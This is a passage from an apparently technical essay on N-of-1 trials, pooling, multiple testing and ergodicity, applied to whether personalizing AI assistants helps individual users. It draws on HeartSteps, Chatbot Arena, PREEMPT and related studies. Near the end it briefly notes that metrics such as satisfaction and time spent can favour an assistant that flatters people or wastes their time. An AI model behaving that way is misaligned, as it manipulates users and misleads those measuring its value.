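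Their alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true effect at once with 95 per cent probability. After *k* blocks, the interval is

estimated effect ± (1/k) × √[((η²S + 1)/η²) × log((η²S + 1)/α²)]

Here α is 0.05, η is a constant chosen in advance, and S is a running total of the variance estimates. In simulations with a real effect, trials that stopped when the interval excluded zero lasted 31 to 33 blocks on average. Every interval contained the true effect in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. How soon a real trial could stop depends on the size of the effect and the noise. The guarantee is approximate, and Malenica and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail early in a trial.

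With ratings out of 100, the formula can give very wide intervals unless the user first subtracts a constant from every rating. If a fair coin chooses the version, each block adds four times the square of its average rating to S, so a rating of 65 adds 16,900. If the user subtracts 65 from every rating, a rating of 75 adds only 400. She must choose the number to subtract before the trial. The subtraction doesn't change the difference between the versions, but here it makes the intervals less than a sixth as wide.

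### Many users

If a developer runs a separate trial for each of 1,000 users, 100 of whom benefit from personalization, one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level will give false findings for about 45 of the other 900. The number of true findings depends on the tests' power.

| Power at the 5% threshold | Threshold used | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
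| 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 30% | 5% | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 46 | 4.5 | 9% |
| 30% | 0.5% | 7 | 4.5 | 38% |

In the second row, most of the findings that personalization helps a user are false. A stricter threshold removes nine-tenths of the false findings but also many true ones, especially when trials are short. Holm's method would be stricter still. Its first threshold for 1,000 users is 0.00005, which would leave a trial from the first row with only 8 per cent power. Benjamini-Hochberg fits better, because a developer who serves thousands of people can tolerate a few mistakes if most findings are true.

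Some users can also appear to have a strong preference by chance, even when everyone is equally likely to choose a given model. In PRISM-X, people made the individual model their first choice 31.8 per cent of the time. If each of the 530 participants had exactly that chance in each of four trials, about five would choose it all four times (0.318<sup>4</sup>, or about 1 per cent) and about 115 would never choose it. A developer who interviewed those five might hear convincing reasons why the model suited them. To show that people differ, the developer would need to find clearly more than five who chose it every time.

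### Did HeartSteps personalize?

*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of comparison for an algorithm that learned about each user separately. The algorithm ran in HeartSteps, a trial of a phone app that encouraged people with mildly raised blood pressure to walk more. Five times a day, it decided whether to send an activity suggestion, then recorded the steps the user took in the next 30 minutes. It sent suggestions more often when it estimated they would help, but always kept some randomness in the decision.

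For some of the 91 users, the algorithm seemed to have learned a clear pattern. For one user, it forecast a benefit from suggestions on almost every day. For another, it forecast more benefit when recent walking in that part of the day had been steady than when it had been variable. But chance results early on can have lasting effects, because each forecast influences the next decision and therefore the data the algorithm receives.

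Ghosh and colleagues first defined a user as "interesting" if the forecast favoured sending them a suggestion on at least 90% or at most 10% of days. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 qualified.

They then simulated data with no personalization to find. For each user, they fitted a model of step counts and set the effect of suggestions to zero. They kept the user's recorded circumstances and the unexplained variation in steps, and reran the learning algorithm from the beginning 500 times. Any interesting pattern in these reruns had to come from chance.

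About 20 per cent of the re-runs produced a count of interesting users at least as extreme as 18, so the total was no evidence of personalization. The researchers then separated high scores from low ones. Seventeen real users had scores of at least 0.9, more than in any of the 500 re-runs. Only one had a score of 0.1 or less, fewer than in any re-run. The combined count had obscured this difference between the real algorithm, which produced high scores, and chance, which tended to produce low ones. Splitting the result after a non-significant total is an extra test, but a count that none of the 500 re-runs reached would still be significant after a correction for two or three tests.

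The researchers also compared each of the 18 users with that user's own re-runs. For 13 of them, chance rarely or never produced a score as extreme. The first user described above had a score of 1, which occurred in none of 500 re-runs. The other five users' scores could easily be due to chance. If every pattern were due to chance, about three of the 63 users would still pass a 5 per cent test, so most of the 13 users' patterns are probably real, though one or two may not be.

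For patterns that depended on circumstances, Ghosh and colleagues removed only the influence of the circumstance in question.

| Circumstance | Interesting users | Compared with the re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether recent walking was steady or variable | 39 of 60 | More than in any re-run |
| Whether the user was at home or work, or elsewhere | 7 of 12 | More than in any re-run |
| How much the user had opened the app | 4 of 43 | Fewer than chance produced |

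The designers had expected use of the app to matter, and the re-runs gave them a reason to reconsider how they measured it.

These results show that the algorithm learned more than chance would explain, but they are weaker evidence that it tailored its decisions to individuals. If suggestions help 17 users nearly all the time, always sending them would serve those users just as well. Most of the 39 users in the first row also showed the same preference for steady periods, which one rule for everybody could capture. The analysis doesn't show that users walked more than they would have with a simpler algorithm. It also assumes that the model of step counts is correct and constant over the 90 days.

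The re-runs could not reproduce the original algorithm exactly, because HeartSteps used estimates when step counts arrived late and later overwrote them with the real figures. In *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) therefore advise developers to keep every input as the algorithm received it, along with the software version and the source of any randomness. A developer would need the same records to check whether an assistant has learned a user's tastes or only built a profile from noise.

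Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, later applied the method to an app that prompts people to brush their teeth. They examined 16 combinations of circumstances, using data from 72 participants, and highlighted three. The algorithm had apparently learned that prompts help in the evening when someone has been brushing poorly, has had few prompts and has not opened the app. It had also apparently learned that prompts do not help in the morning when someone already brushes well, has had several prompts and uses the app. Both patterns stood out from 500 re-runs. The third pattern, an apparent morning benefit for poor brushers who had received several prompts, looked like chance. Because the algorithm used one model for all participants, the test checked whether it had learned at all, not whether it had adapted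 to individuals.

### Does one user need to correct for everyone else?

The project manager might object that tests on strangers are irrelevant to her result. She ran one trial with one primary outcome, and if personalization does nothing for her, her risk of a false finding is 5 per cent however many other people the developer tests. Holm's method would require stronger evidence from her trial each time another user signed up, which is hard to justify when she is deciding only about her own assistant.

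This argument is right that the number of other tests does not matter to her, but their results do. In the first row of the table of 1,000 users, a positive result is correct 64 per cent of the time. If half of all users benefited, the same tests would give 400 true findings and 25 false ones, and a positive result would be correct 94 per cent of the time. Both percentages would stay the same if the developer tested a million users. The share of people who benefit matters to her because she can use it to judge how plausible a benefit was before she began. If few people like her benefit, she should want stronger evidence before she hands over her conversations.

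She also needs to know how she heard about the result. If she planned the trial and would have seen the outcome either way, she can take its p-value at face value. If the developer tested everyone without telling them and wrote only to users whose results looked positive, her result was selected, and she should ask how many users the developer tested and what share of them had results like hers.

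The developer, by contrast, decides for all 1,000 people, so it is responsible for the 45 false findings as well as the 80 true ones. It should control the false discovery rate or use partial pooling, which pulls extreme individual results towards the average and so reduces the need for a separate correction.

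## Combining results across users

Suppose the developer has also run the project manager's trial on many other users. It can combine the results to estimate the average effect of personalization, to find out how much the effect really differs between users, or to improve the estimate for one user. Each aim requires a different calculation.

### Why users seem to differ more than they do

In the project manager's trial, each pair of days gave one difference between the two versions' ratings. For any user, that difference is the sum of three parts:

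difference = T + δ + e

T is the average effect across all users, δ is how far this user's true effect lies from T, and e is the noise in that pair. The treatment-by-person interaction is the variation in δ from user to user. If δ has variance ψ², the noise in a pair has variance 2σ², and each user completes *k* pairs, the variance of the users' average differences is

observed variance = ψ² + 2σ²/k

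The variance in users' estimated effects comes from real differences between users and from noise in each estimate, which statisticians call variance components. Suppose users' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each user's paired differences have a standard deviation of 20. With ten pairs per user, the observed variance is 2² + 20²/10 = 44, which is a standard deviation of 6.6, so users appear to differ more than three times as much as they really do.

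If each user tries each version only once, the developer cannot tell δ from e. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* notes that people who seem to respond in a first crossover often do not respond in a second. Extra ratings within the same period do not solve the problem, because the same chance factors affect them all. The developer has to switch each user back and forth several times to see how much the difference varies from one pair to the next. It can then estimate 2σ² from that variation, divide by *k*, and subtract the result from the observed variance.

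*Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) gives an example with simulated data in which twelve asthma patients each take two drugs in three pairs of periods. The outcome is the volume of air they can breathe out in one second. The patients' average differences between the drugs range from 50 to 348 millilitres, so one patient seems to benefit about seven times as much as another.

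Most of this range is noise. Each patient's average has a standard error of 88.9 ml, or a variance of about 7,900, which is more than four-fifths of the variance of the twelve averages (about 9,670). The remaining variance, roughly 1,770, comes from differences in the true effects, which therefore have a standard deviation of about 42 ml. If all twelve patients had the same true effect, their averages would still vary this much about one time in three.

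The real spread among patients also affects the precision of the overall average, which was 188.7 ml. Its standard error is 25.6 ml for these twelve patients and 28.4 ml for patients in general, because a different twelve might have had different true effects. More pairs per patient would reduce the noise but not the uncertainty that comes from which patients were sampled. A developer who wants to know the average effect across all its users therefore gains more from recruiting new users than from extending each trial.

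A developer can estimate the spread between users even when each user's own result is too noisy to use. In PRISM-X, each of 530 people compared the models in four trials. If the difference between two models' ratings has a standard deviation of about 31 points within a person, those data could probably detect a true spread of six or seven points between people, but they would not show which people gained.

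### Do Chatbot Arena users want different models?

On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two language models' answers, and the site combines the votes into an overall ranking. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate ranking of 20 models for each of 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. These users had asked 59 questions on average.

Gârbacea and colleagues used two methods to rank models from users' votes. Elo adjusts two models' scores after each vote, while Bradley-Terry estimates all the models' strengths at once from the full set of votes. The researchers then measured the correlation between each user's ranking and the overall one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry. They conclude that overall rankings don't reflect most users' preferences.

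Before accepting this, we need to know how much results would differ between users with identical preferences. Each vote compares two models, so 59 votes give each of the 20 models about six appearances. A win rate from six appearances has a standard error of about 0.20. A model that wins half its comparisons in the long run could easily win two out of six for one user and four out of six for another.

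Suppose all users had the same preferences, and the models' true win rates ran evenly from 30 to 70 per cent. A user's observed win rates would then correlate with the true ones at only about 0.5. If the true rates ran from 35 to 65 per cent, the correlation would be about 0.4. The Elo result of 0.43 is therefore close to what we might see if users had identical preferences. For a user with 25 votes, each model appears two or three times, and the expected correlation is even lower.

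The Bradley-Terry result is harder to interpret. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that this method is more sensitive to individual preferences, which Elo averages away. But both methods used the same votes, and noise tends to weaken a correlation rather than create one. If most users' preferences had nothing to do with the overall ranking, the average correlation under Elo should not have been 0.43. The Bradley-Terry estimates may be unstable with so few votes. A model that has won or lost all its comparisons, as often happens when it has appeared only two or three times, has no finite estimate under this method.

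The paper's confidence intervals and significance tests check whether the average correlation differs from zero, but not whether it differs from the correlation that identical users would produce. Gârbacea and colleagues could check this by keeping each user's list of match-ups and drawing the winners at random from the overall win rates, much as the HeartSteps researchers re-ran their algorithm on data with no personalization to find. They could also split each user's votes in half at random. If tastes differ, two halves from the same user should agree more than halves from different users.

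They do offer other evidence that the differences are real. They trained neural networks to predict a user's ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of the user's questions. For Elo ratings, the average error was 0.450, compared with 0.688 for a baseline that gave every user the average ratings. For Bradley-Terry ratings, the error fell from 0.510 to 0.450. If users' rankings differed only by chance, topics and style should not help predict them.

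These predictions come from only 18 validation users, after training on 97. The researchers also chose the networks' design by searching for the lowest error on those same 18 users, so some of the improvement may be luck. Part of the Elo improvement may also arise because the researchers trained the Elo network to keep absolute errors small, while the baseline used the mean, which is not the best guess by that measure when ratings are skewed. A test on new users would show how much of the improvement is real.

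Even then, differences in users' preferences might reflect their tasks more than their tastes. If one model is better at mathematics, people who ask about mathematics will prefer it, and a separate ranking for each topic would serve them well. Users of Chatbot Arena may well differ a lot, but the study does not show by how much.

### Borrowing from other users

The project manager's average was 4.0 points in favour of the personalized version, with a squared standard error of 1.67. Suppose the developer has found that the average effect among its users is 1.5 points, and that the true effect varies between users with a standard deviation of 2 points. Her result is well above average, so some of it is probably luck.

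Partial pooling corrects for this by combining her average with everyone else's. The weight on her own data is

w = ψ² / (ψ² + s²)

where s² is the squared standard error of her own average. In her case, this is 4/(4 + 1.67) = 0.71. The pooled estimate is

1.5 + 0.71 × (4.0 − 1.5) = 3.3 points

Her standard error also falls, from 1.29 to 1.08, because the other users' results make very large and very small effects less plausible. This calculation treats the developer's population figures as exact, which is reasonable only if they come from many users.

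If her ratings had been noisier, her own data would have received less weight. The last column of the table shows a second user, whose own average is 4.0 points against the personalized version.

| Standard deviation of paired differences | Weight on own data after ten pairs | Pooled estimate if own average is +4.0 | Pooled estimate if own average is −4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 0.71 | +3.3 | −2.4 |
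| 10 | 0.29 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| 20 | 0.09 | +1.7 | +1.0 |

In the last row, ten pairs barely change what the developer would have guessed without a trial. A user's own data would need 100 pairs to get half the weight. The second user's estimate would also have the opposite sign from her own result.

Shrinkage is similarly strong in the asthma example, where each patient's own data get a weight of about 0.18. The highest estimate falls from 348 to 218 ml and the lowest rises from 50 to 163 ml, while the standard error halves, from 88.9 to 44.5 ml. Araujo and colleagues also repeated the analysis after deleting some of the data, which left one patient with only a single pair, with a difference of 132 ml. The pooled estimate for that patient was 190 ml, almost the same as the overall average of 194.5 ml.

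A developer can choose which quantities in the model to pool across users. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* describes three options for each quantity: estimate it separately for each person, assume it is the same for everyone, or partially pool it by assuming that people's values come from a common distribution. The developer of an assistant could estimate each user's usual rating separately, since some people are generous and others strict, and pool only the effect of personalization. Assuming that everyone's ratings are equally noisy would be riskier, because some users are much less consistent than others.

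The method also needs enough users to estimate the spread between them. For conventional meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies, the same review advises great care with fewer than ten studies and suggests avoiding this kind of model with fewer than five. It adds that researchers have not yet checked whether those limits hold for N-of-1 trials.

### Users whom personalization harms

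Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average. In the first row of the table, it reduces the expected squared error from 1.67 to 1.18. Estimates improve only for users whose true effects are within about 3.1 points of the average, which is 88 per cent of users if true effects follow a bell curve. Estimates get worse for the other 12 per cent, including some users whom personalization harms.

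The problem is more serious if the harmed users form a distinct group. Suppose personalization makes 10 per cent of users 4.5 points worse off and everyone else about 2.2 points better off. The average effect is still 1.5 and the standard deviation is still 2, so a developer looking only at those two figures could not distinguish this population from one in which the effects follow a bell curve.

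Suppose a harmed user in this population completes ten pairs, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 20. Her pooled estimate will be positive about 95 per cent of the time, so the developer will almost always tell her that personalization helps. Her own average would be negative about 76 per cent of the time, but if the developer relied on each user's own average, it would also wrongly warn 37 per cent of the users who benefit. With data this noisy, the developer can't reliably identify harmed users from either estimate.

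More pairs would help, and so would a better description of the population. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that a bell curve may be the wrong model if patients fall into a few groups with different responses. The developer could test whether a model with two or more groups fits the results better. It could also pull each user's estimate towards the average for similar users. For example, if personalization tends to harm people who use the assistant mainly for advice on conflicts, a new user of that kind should not have her estimate pulled towards the average for programmers. The developer would first have to check that the groups really differ, since noise alone can make them look different.

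Pooling is most justified when the developer knows nothing about a user except her ratings. If the user has a specific reason to think she is unusual, such as a disability that changes how she uses the assistant, the average of other users is a poor starting point. She would do better to run a longer trial and give her own results more weight.

### Can a group result apply to one person?

Some psychologists object more fundamentally to applying group results to individuals. Their argument depends on ergodicity, a concept from thermodynamics. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) explains that a process is ergodic if it is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over time, and homogeneous, meaning that those properties are the same for everyone. When a process is ergodic, studying many people once gives the same results as studying one person many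 times.

Peter Molenaar brought the concept into psychology and used it in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004) to call for more research on individuals. *The New Person-Specific Paradigm in Psychology* explains that analyses of differences between people cannot be applied to what happens within one person unless the process meets these strict conditions.

For example, people who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual. Similarly, users with a large stored memory might rate their assistants higher than users with a small one, because people who like an assistant use it more and so build up more memory. That would not mean that adding memory raises any user's ratings.

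Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, compared correlations across many people at one moment with correlations within each person over time. They used six sets of repeated measurements, mostly of mood and symptoms. In one sample of 78 people, the correlation between depressed mood and worry averaged 0.71 across people. Within individuals, it averaged 0.40 and ranged from −0.11 to 0.89. Across the six samples, within-person correlations varied two to four times as much from one individual to another as group correlations did from one moment to another.

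In the last comparison, the spread of the snapshots mainly reflects how precisely the researchers had measured the group's correlation. Fisher and colleagues treat it as a prediction of how much individuals should vary and find it alarming that so many fall outside it, but there was no reason to expect individuals to fall within that range. We should also check how much of the variation between individuals is noise, as with the users of Chatbot Arena. Each person in the sample of 78 had supplied about 130 measurements on average. After the researchers removed the influence of each measurement on the next, the individual correlations had a standard deviation of 0.21. Noise would explain only about a seventh of the variance in these correlations, so the differences between people were mostly real, which is a more favourable result than for Chatbot Arena.

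But group results can still be useful when a process is not ergodic. Adolf and Fried make this point in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, a reply to Fisher and colleagues. One of Hamaker and Schuurman's own examples supports it. In it, a drink lowers everyone's anxiety by the same amount, although people who drink more are more anxious in general. The process is not ergodic, because people differ in their usual levels of drinking and anxiety, but an experiment that randomly assigned drinks could still find the shared effect.

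Users may differ in how generously they rate, how much their ratings vary, and whether they improve with practice, and still gain the same 1.5 points from personalization. How well the average applies to one user depends on ψ, the true spread in the effect. The average is a good estimate for everyone if ψ is close to zero but a poor guide to any one user if ψ is large, and only repeated trials can show which case applies. Fisher and colleagues found wide differences in how moods and symptoms go together, which makes a large ψ more plausible but does not measure it, since they did not study the effect of any treatment.

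Daza mentions the ergodicity information index, which measures how much information researchers lose by describing everyone with a single between-person structure. The index could help a developer decide whether to study users individually or in subgroups.

### A per-user measure in the Delft study

The choice of outcome measure can also hide differences between users. *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs* (Slanina, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether a system could adapt to what each person considers toxic. It used stored data from PRISM, so no users judged the new answers. Slanina used each participant's past ratings to build a profile of their sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and profanity. A language model wrote eight answers to each of 200 requests, and the system chose the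 one that best fitted the requester's profile. Slanina repeated this four times with new sets of answers.

The first outcome was the average difference in toxicity between the answer the system chose and the answer the participant had originally preferred. Four methods of choosing reduced this error by 23 to 28 per cent, compared with an answer the system had not selected. Slanina then gave the system another participant's profile, picked at random, as a version of the other-user control. With the simplest method, the average error hardly changed (0.01440 instead of 0.01432, p = 0.42).

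The second outcome was the rate of boundary violations. For the kinds of toxicity to which a participant was more sensitive than most, Slanina counted how often the chosen answer was more toxic than the one that participant had preferred. The rate was 41.2 per cent with the participant's own profile and 44.5 per cent with a random person's (p = 0.0003). It was 42.8 per cent with a profile averaged over everyone, so about half of the improvement came from avoiding a badly matched profile. Similarly, in the news-sorting experiment described earlier, using someone else's history hurt the results more than using the user's own history helped them.

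Slanina concludes that the effect on individuals is real but that the average error is too coarse to detect it. The average weights all six kinds of toxicity equally, so changes a person would not notice can hide a better match on the kinds they mind. Slanina tried more than one new measure, but a p-value of 0.0003 would remain significant after correction for a dozen tests.

Another weakness is that the effect was clear for only one of the four methods. It was suggestive for a second (p = 0.07) and absent for the two that used language models as judges. More importantly, the same profile both guided the choice of answer and determined which kinds of toxicity counted as violations. A system told to avoid insults for a particular person will naturally produce fewer insults for that person. The result shows that the system followed the profile, but not that the participants would have liked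 its answers better. Slanina would need their ratings of the new answers to show that.

Slanina also warns that this kind of personalization can pull people with unusual profiles towards the average, because it relies on an automatic toxicity detector with known racial bias. A developer that looked only at average error might miss this too.

### What a developer should report

A developer that has run trials on many users should report the average effect, the true spread between users, and the share of users whom personalization harms, each with its uncertainty. The share is the hardest to estimate because the obvious ways to count it give the wrong answer. The table uses the population described above, with an average effect of 1.5 points, a true standard deviation of 2, and ten pairs per user with a noise standard deviation of 20. It assumes true effects follow a bell curve.

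| Method | Share of users who appear to be harmed |
|---|---|
| Count the users whose own average is negative | 41% |
| Count the users whose pooled estimate is negative | Less than 1% |
| Calculate the share from the estimated average and true spread | 23% |

The correct answer is 23 per cent. Users' own averages vary more than the users really do because they include noise. Pooling gives the best single guess for each user, but it pulls the estimates towards the overall average, so together they understate how widely users vary.

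The uncertainty can be large even in a big study. With 1,000 users and ten noisy pairs each, a 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation would run from zero to about 2.8 points. The share of users harmed could then be anywhere from almost zero to about 30 per cent. If paired differences had a standard deviation of 4.1, as the project manager's did, the interval for the share would narrow to roughly 20 to 25 per cent. A developer that reported only the central estimate, 23 per cent, would make the two studies look equally informative.

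The developer should also report how badly users are harmed. Under the bell curve, 23 per cent of users lose something, but only 4 per cent lose more than two points. In the population with a distinct minority, 10 per cent of users are harmed, and each of them loses 4.5 points. The developer should calculate the shares under both kinds of model and report the results separately if they disagree.

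Dropouts can bias all of these figures. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* describes a series of diet trials in which only 24 of 54 participants completed all four periods, and 21 left before trying each diet once. Those who finished had better results than those who dropped out. If users abandon a trial because the personalized version annoys them, the remaining users will make it look better and safer than it is. The developer should report how many people left and which version they were using at the time.

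The developer should give each user her own average, the pooled estimate, and the number of pairs used to calculate each. If her average and the pooled estimate have opposite signs, the developer should offer her a longer trial before recommending that she leave personalization on.

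## Whether testing people one at a time improves decisions

A trial is useful for decisions only if people choose better with it than without it. Suppose the developer tells the project manager that personalization helps her, and she leaves it on, as she would have done anyway. Her trial was sound, but it took twenty days of record-keeping and didn't change her decision. Medical researchers have tested whether trials improve decisions by randomly assigning some patients to an N-of-1 trial and others to usual care, then comparing how the two groups fare.

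### The PREEMPT trial

Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues (2018) report PREEMPT, one of the largest of these experiments, in *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials*. They randomly assigned 215 people in northern California with chronic musculoskeletal pain, 108 to an N-of-1 trial run through a phone app and 107 to usual care.

Each patient in the N-of-1 group met a clinician and chose two treatments to compare. The options included acetaminophen, anti-inflammatory drugs, opioids, massage, meditation and exercise, alone or in combination. Patients used each treatment for one or two weeks at a time and repeated the comparison two to four times, and each trial lasted 4 to 12 weeks. An app randomized the order of treatments and notified patients when to switch. Patients used it to report their pain and five other symptoms, such as drowsiness, every day. They knew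 which treatment they were using, because treatments as different as massage and pills can't be disguised. Afterwards, most patients reviewed graphs of their results with their clinician.

After six months, pain interfered less with daily life in both groups. The N-of-1 group improved by 1.36 points more on a scale from 41 to 78, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.91 points better to 0.19 points worse (p = 0.09). Patients in the N-of-1 group also reported more shared decision-making about their medication. They did no better on the other secondary outcomes, which included pain intensity, overall health and trust in the clinician.

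This result does not rule out a modest benefit. The trial fell 29 short of the 244 participants planned in its protocol, *The PREEMPT study*, but the shortfall probably made little difference. With the same effect and spread, a full sample would have given a p-value of about 0.07.

### Other comparisons with usual care

*A scoping review of randomized trials assessing the impact of n-of-1 trials* (2022) found twelve studies, eight with published results. Only one showed a benefit in its main outcome. In that study, parents of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder found the drug methylphenidate more acceptable after an N-of-1 trial. However, the researchers compared clinics, one of which routinely ran N-of-1 trials, rather than randomizing the children. They also had eight-week results for fewer than half of the participants.

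Five of the studies found benefits in secondary outcomes, such as lower medication use or more satisfied parents. Almost all fell short of their planned size or never set one, so the method remains poorly tested. One trial in 49 young people with high blood pressure, unpublished at the time of the review, later estimated a 69 to 74 per cent probability that N-of-1 trials improved their blood pressure control.

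The largest comparison in the review, *Individualized Studies of Triggers of Paroxysmal Atrial Fibrillation* by Marcus, Modrow and colleagues, had 446 participants with an intermittent irregular heartbeat. Those in the N-of-1 group each picked a suspected trigger, such as caffeine or poor sleep, and spent six weeks exposing themselves to it or avoiding it, in one-week blocks in random order. The control group only monitored their hearts. Quality of life did not differ between the groups at ten weeks. In the four weeks after testing, the N-of-1 group reported about 40 per cent fewer daily episodes than the control group, though knowing they had taken part in an experiment on triggers may have affected what they reported.

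When Marcus and colleagues combined the individual trials, only alcohol clearly raised the risk of an episode; caffeine, the most commonly suspected trigger, did not. Someone who had given up coffee unnecessarily could benefit from learning this, but a count of episodes would not show the benefit.

### What people do with their results

Kravitz, Marois and colleagues (2021), in *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials*, followed up 87 PREEMPT patients who had finished their trials. The researchers asked patients before the trial, and again after they received their results, which treatment they preferred. They then compared the answers with the trial data, using four definitions of a clear winner.

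| Definition of a clear winner | Trials with a winner (of 87) | Patient then preferred the winner | Patient preferred the loser | Patient unsure or chose something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly less pain | 21 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Any improvement in pain and in three of five other symptoms | 55 | 36 | 11 | 8 |
| Any improvement in a weighted average of all symptoms | 44 | 29 | 11 | 4 |
| Significant improvement in that average | 29 | 17 | 9 | 3 |

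Under the loosest definition, in the second row, 24 of the 36 patients who preferred the winner had preferred it from the start, so at most 12 of the 87 patients moved to the winner because of their results. Under the definition in the first row, at most four did. Three patients had data that significantly contradicted their original preference, and none of them switched. Under every definition, at least about three-quarters of the patients without a clear winner also named a preferred treatment.

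Forty per cent of the patients changed their answer between the two interviews. Some would have done so without a trial, but the study had no comparison group to show how many. In the memory experiment described earlier, about a third of repeated judgments changed within three days.

Patients who went against their data may have had good reasons. Many had lived with pain for years and had tried treatments informally, and a few weeks of noisy data may deserve less weight than that experience. Some may have cared more about avoiding constipation than about a small difference in pain, or wanted to avoid the stigma of opioids. But if a patient would keep the same treatment whatever the data showed, the trial cannot improve the choice.

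Patients in earlier trials seem to have followed their results more often. *N-of-1 trials in the medical literature*, a 2011 review, had information on later treatment for 488 people. Their decisions agreed with the trial results in 54 per cent of cases and went against them in 8 per cent, while the results were ambiguous in the other 38 per cent. These figures come only from reports that covered later treatment, and trials that worked well may be overrepresented in those reports.

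Part of the difficulty is that people find the results hard to read. *Patient Perceptions of Their Own Data in mHealth Technology–Enabled N-of-1 Trials* (Whitney, Ward and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 33 PREEMPT patients, who valued their symptom diaries at least as much as the final comparison. Of the 30 who ranked the graphs, 16 ranked one of the two showing statistical uncertainty as the least helpful. One man invented a third treatment plan and followed it for the second half of his trial.

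People's expectations also affect how they interpret results. In *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Influence of mHealth-Supported N-of-1 Trials*, Kravitz, Aguilera and colleagues (2020) surveyed 259 volunteers who had tested meditation, gratitude journals, exercise or acts of kindness on themselves for 30 days. Of those who recalled being confident beforehand, 68 per cent read their results as favourable, compared with 53 per cent of the others. Measured benefit and prior confidence together explained 14 per cent of the variation in how enthusiastic people were about the activity afterwards. Replacing measured benefit with each person's own interpretation of the results raised this to 33 per cent.

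Once the researchers accounted for how people interpreted the results, the measured benefit had no significant further influence. It may still have mattered indirectly, because people presumably based their interpretations partly on the data. Positive results raised enthusiasm most among people who had expected little, so a trial may be most useful to someone who doubts that the treatment works.

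### Why the benefits are small, and what differs for AI assistants

A trial like PREEMPT can miss real improvements because few patients change treatment. It had 80 per cent power to detect an average difference of about 2.2 points. If 12 in 87 patients moved to a better treatment because of their results, each would have had to gain about 16 points to raise the average that much. N-of-1 trials could therefore help a few people considerably without a detectable change in the group's average.

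Few patients in PREEMPT had a clear result to act on. McDonald, McGree and Bazzano (2019) point out in a letter that more than three-quarters of the trials found neither treatment superior, and suggest that one or two weeks may be too short for treatments such as exercise or acupuncture. The two treatments may also have been about equally good. Trials of AI assistants face both problems, since one person's ratings are noisy and the average advantage of individual adaptation in PRISM-X was small.

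Cost is much less of an obstacle for software than for drugs. *Conduct and Implementation of Personalized Trials in Research and Practice* (Kravitz and Duan, 2022) cites an Australian estimate of AU$23,280 to set up one drug trial protocol and about AU$600 for each patient. A software developer doesn't need a pharmacist to prepare capsules, and can switch a user between versions in seconds and reuse the same system for everyone.

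An assistant can save every conversation automatically, but the user still has to record her own judgments, such as whether she later regretted the advice, and few people do that unprompted. In the study of meditation and similar activities, 188 of the 447 people who enrolled never completed the final survey. In the atrial fibrillation trial, 28 per cent did not finish. Dropout doesn't explain PREEMPT's result, since 95 of its 108 N-of-1 patients completed their trials.

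A user testing an AI assistant also has less time than a patient testing a drug to benefit from what she learns. Kravitz and Duan call N-of-1 results provisional because new treatments appear and patients' conditions change. A pain drug may stay the same for decades, whereas a developer may replace an assistant's model within months.

Software could at least ensure that results are used. A developer could make the winning version the default, so the user would not have to interpret a graph. The user should still be able to reject it, because she may know something her ratings don't reflect.

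### Letting a model suggest what to test

*Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*, the January 2026 paper mentioned in the first section, proposes using N-of-1 trials to test a large model's suggestions when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. It argues that predictions cannot replace these trials, citing models that predicted schizophrenia treatment outcomes well within one clinical trial but did no better than chance in others.

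The paper illustrates this with Alice, an invented patient who has 12 migraine days a month. The model estimates the probability that each of four treatments is the best for her, and any treatment above 25 per cent qualifies for a trial. Sleep regularity (32 per cent) and magnesium (30 per cent) qualify, while caffeine reduction (23 per cent) and the drug propranolol (15 per cent) do not. Alice then tries magnesium, regular sleep and a placebo for two fortnights each, in random order. The system combines her results with the model's original estimates and calculates a 90 per cent chance that magnesium reduces her migraines by at least two days a month.

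No real patient took part, and all the figures are invented. The trial would also be too short to support such a conclusion by itself. If each day independently carries a 40 per cent risk of migraine, the difference between two fortnights on magnesium and two on a placebo has a standard error of about 1.8 days per fortnight, which is twice the size of a reduction of two days a month (0.9 days per fortnight). Unless the effect were much larger than that, most of the confidence would have to come from the model's original estimate, which the trial was supposed to check.

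The 25 per cent threshold also does not account for how much Alice would gain from a treatment or how much it might harm her. The paper addresses risk separately. Patients could test lifestyle changes and supplements after giving informed consent, and common medicines under a clinician's supervision, but surgery and chemotherapy would require evidence from conventional trials.

The paper suggests using the same method on AI systems, for example to compare replies with and without memory, or a formal style with a casual one. It gives no results for this either. Its proposed outcomes include user satisfaction and time spent, which can favour an assistant that flatters people or wastes their time.

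### When a trial on one user is worth running

A user can compare what she expects to gain from a trial with what it will cost her:

net value = G × D − C

G is the average daily improvement she can expect from choosing after the trial instead of before it. D is the number of days the result will stay valid, and C is what she loses by running the trial, including from days on the worse version.

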